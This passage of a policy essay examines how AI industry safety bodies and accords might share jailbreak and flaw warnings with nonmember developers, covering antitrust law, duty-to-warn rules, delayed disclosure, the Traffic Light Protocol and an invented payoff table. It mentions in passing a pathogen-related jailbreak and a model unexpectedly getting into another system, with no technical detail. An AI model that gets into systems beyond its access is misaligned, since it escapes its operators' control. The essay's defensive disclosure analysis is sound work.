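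The drawback is that the Forum may one day need to warn a company it has been watching. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of copying. CAISI also found that DeepSeek had weak safeguards. DeepSeek's engineers might well suspect a trap if the Forum sent them a warning, and the Forum's members might hesitate to send one.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their second body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December 2026, there was still no news of its launch.

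The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He based the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

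US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members, so FINRA doesn't need to attract them with members-only information. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has said what enforcement powers their proposed body would have. Without legal backing, it would have to find its own way to get companies to join and follow its rules.

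*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, gives the fullest description of the plan. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how laboratories should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group was still debating whether the body should run tests itself, since CAISI already does some testing.

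The entry rules were undecided too. The working group didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little say in its standards.

None of these plans mentions warnings for outsiders. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* reports that the body may define which incidents count as serious and what information companies must share about them, for instance when a model unexpectedly gets into another system. How much such a rule would help nonmembers depends on who receives the information, which is apparently still undecided.

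A standards body could still help outsiders without sending them anything confidential. If it publishes its standards, any developer can follow them, while it can reserve its certificate for companies that pass an audit. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a similar but separate effort, Appia. Appia would write open specifications, and third parties would check whether a model or product met them.

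### The White House Accord and the Paris call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains very little about sharing. Each company that signed agreed to set up its own internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives reports. The only joint activity is regular meetings about standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

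The Accord and the Forum have different members. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but aren't in the Forum. Microsoft is in the Forum, and its chief executive attended the ceremony but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the signatories choose to discuss particular flaws at the meetings, xAI could hear from companies that don't share with it now.

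The White House told CNA that the administration met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company was to hire an auditor and form its internal team by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place a month later. None of the announced deadlines concerned telling other developers about a flaw.

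The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, goes further. Its signatories include ten AI companies and six governments, among them France and Canada. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and give early warnings. Its stated aim is to prevent failures from cascading and to respond to new threats together.

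Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral and Cohere, which are outside the Forum. Mistral had the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Cohere's chief executive had called the big American laboratories a "cartel" two months earlier. Their signatures suggest that some outsiders will accept duties when they are invited in from the start, although a promise is easy to make when nobody enforces it. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this one. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed.

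### Antitrust in both directions

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can break it by exchanging information, which may be collusion, or by withholding information from a rival, which may shut the rival out.

Six companies can collude to keep prices high without an explicit deal, just by telling one another what they plan to charge. Safety talks can slow AI development in a similar way. If each company knows how long the others will spend testing their next models, none needs to hurry. That might make the world safer, but customers would wait longer for better products. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the Accord's regular meetings may raise the same concern.

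Sharing information about jailbreaks is much less likely to raise antitrust concerns than sharing prices. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns, because the information is usually technical. Sharing information about capabilities of concern carries more antitrust risk, because a company that tells five rivals what its unreleased model can do is also telling them about its next product.

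A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create an antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It was reportedly part of a defence bill by September, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said safety mattered more than getting an exemption first, and that his company, Google and Anthropic had already been working together for several weeks.

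An antitrust exemption for sharing safety information wouldn't clearly protect a decision to exclude nonmembers from it. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's 1945 ruling against the Associated Press, which also pooled information for members only. Its by-laws barred member newspapers from supplying news to nonmembers and helped them keep local competitors from joining. The Court found the by-laws illegal even though the excluded newspapers could buy news from other agencies.

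The Court was more lenient in a 1985 case about a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supply shop. It held that an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A safety body would therefore have a stronger legal position if outsiders could compete well without its information, but they would then have less reason to join. Withholding information they needed would be a stronger incentive, but it would also look more like an attempt to shut rivals out.

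An industry body can reduce the risk by admitting any company that meets published safety criteria and by sending urgent warnings to every developer that needs them. These warnings contain no prices or release dates, and they help the rivals that receive them compete.

### A duty to warn

Under a duty to warn, anyone in the body who finds a flaw must tell every developer whose model has it, including nonmembers. The developer gets enough detail to reproduce the flaw as soon as members have fixed it in their own models. The finder doesn't have to tell anyone else.

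American intelligence agencies have a rule of this kind. A 2015 directive requires them to warn the intended victims, including foreigners, when they learn of a planned killing or kidnapping. American officials said they had warned Iran before a bombing in January 2024 and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March, without requiring either government to join a group first.

An AI developer that finds a jailbreak would have to find out which other developers' models it affects. Trying it on another company's public model takes minutes, but nobody can test every altered copy of every open-weight model, so the duty to warn would have to be limited to the original developers. The finder also has to consider who else might get the warning. Since 2021 China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days. It is unclear whether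 this covers jailbreaks, but an industry body should assume that a Chinese recipient may have to pass the warning on. Fixing members' models before warning nonmembers removes most of that danger.

### Delayed release

Waiting to tell the public about a flaw can protect people, but delay in telling the affected developers can endanger them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the repair. In 2025 it also began a trial of announcing which product is affected within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. This alerts users early while giving attackers little information.

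Outsiders fared worse with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's private data. Google's researchers told chipmakers in June 2017, and a group of large companies spent months preparing repairs before the news came out in January 2018. Many smaller cloud companies used the same processors but learned of the flaws only when the public did. TechCrunch reported that several of them banded together on Slack to work out what to do.

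A safety body that gave its members a 90-day head start on jailbreaks would put nonmembers in the position of those small cloud companies. The delay makes more sense for a general method, such as a better way of supervising agents. A nonmember would go without the method's benefits for three months, but the delay wouldn't leave a known vulnerability in its product.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

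Security teams often label sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that show how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the definitions.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people it was given to |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
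| Amber+Strict | Only people in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The protocol is quick because nobody has to negotiate a new agreement for each message. It has no legal force of its own, so it depends on trust or a separate contract.

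It also doesn't determine who first receives the message. If one of the Forum's members labelled the pathogen jailbreak amber, the other five couldn't email it to the seventh company without permission. The finder can avoid this by writing an amber version with the working details and a green version with a short warning. WANO's "open distribution" category is roughly equivalent to clear.

How widely information labeled green can be shared depends on how the body defines its community. Defining it as "members" makes the label another way to exclude nonmembers, but if it means "people responsible for securing AI models", an engineer at a nonmember company can receive the information too.

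### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program tells security companies about flaws in Microsoft's products before the public. An antivirus company can then have a defence ready when Microsoft releases the fix, which attackers study to find the flaw. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement and show that they make defensive products. Early access is valuable to them, and they can lose it. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for breaking the agreement.

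In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. It had seen the first attempts on 7 July, a day before it released its first fix. A researcher at the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that participants in the programme had received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft investigated whether a participant had leaked the information, though the timing alone doesn't prove that one did.

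That August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted some Chinese companies' access and would no longer give them sample attack code. Microsoft applied the change to participants in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. It said they would get a general written description when it released the fix publicly.

Microsoft excluded companies because the code might leak to their governments. It didn't use the restriction to recruit anyone, and the Chinese companies had already joined. It withheld the most dangerous information and kept sending the rest. An AI safety body could similarly tell a Chinese developer about a weakness in its agents without sending a working attack.

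But the case gives less support to withholding a warning from an affected developer. The Chinese restriction delays an extra layer of protection, but Microsoft still knows about the flaw and can repair it. Withholding a warning from the seventh company can prevent the repair itself, because nobody who can repair its model knows about the flaw.

### Open findings with reserved services

A body could also send its findings to every developer but reserve for members the help that takes its experts' time. Members would get peer reviews, training, assistance during an incident and supervised use of hazardous test sets. They might also get a certificate to show customers and insurers. Nonmembers would learn, for example, that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of behaviour, but would have to fix their own systems without the body's help.

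Services are easier to reserve for members than findings are, because an engineer at a member company can forward a report in seconds but can't pass on a service such as a two-week inspection.

The weakness is that free riding returns. The leading laboratories may also see little value in the services if they already know most of what the others could teach them. They would then join mainly to get the certificate, influence the standards or make an accident elsewhere less likely.

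### One flaw under each rule

Suppose the members fix the pathogen jailbreak in their own models within a week. The seventh company also needs a week to fix its model once it hears about the flaw, and attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding the flaw independently.

Suppose also that membership is worth 100 a year to the seventh company. Warnings about its own models account for 20 of this, the members' other findings for 40, and services for 40. The duties of membership cost it 70. Under delayed release, findings that arrive three months late are worth half as much. All these numbers are invented.

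| Rule | When the seventh company hears | Chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Never | 65% within a year | 30 |
| Duty to warn | After 1 week | 4% | 10 |
| Delayed release | After 13 weeks | 25% | 0 |
| Traffic Light Protocol, amber | Only if the finder agrees | 65% within a year if it doesn't | 30 |
| Traffic Light Protocol, green to all developers | After 1 week | 4% | −30 |
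| Open findings, reserved services | After 1 week | 4% | −30 |

The duty to warn gives the company the urgent part of the package but leaves most of the package for members, so joining is still worthwhile. Under delayed release, the company is about six times as likely to be attacked before it repairs its model as under the duty to warn, and it has less reason to join. If late findings were worth less than a third as much as prompt ones, delayed release would give it more reason to join than the duty to warn, but this would not reduce its risk of attack. If the body published the jailbreak to everyone in week 13, attackers would get it on the same day as the company, which would then need another week to repair its model.

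If the body publishes all its findings, nobody joins in this example, because its services are worth 40 and the duties cost 70. A certificate worth more than 30 to the company would close the gap. So would a government or an insurer that required membership, which is roughly how FINRA and INPO get their members. A body without such outside help has a reason to keep some findings for members, but warnings are a poor choice of what to withhold. They make up only a fifth of what the company gains from membership, and the table leaves out most of the people a missed warning would hurt.

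For a company that can't join, the last column makes no difference.
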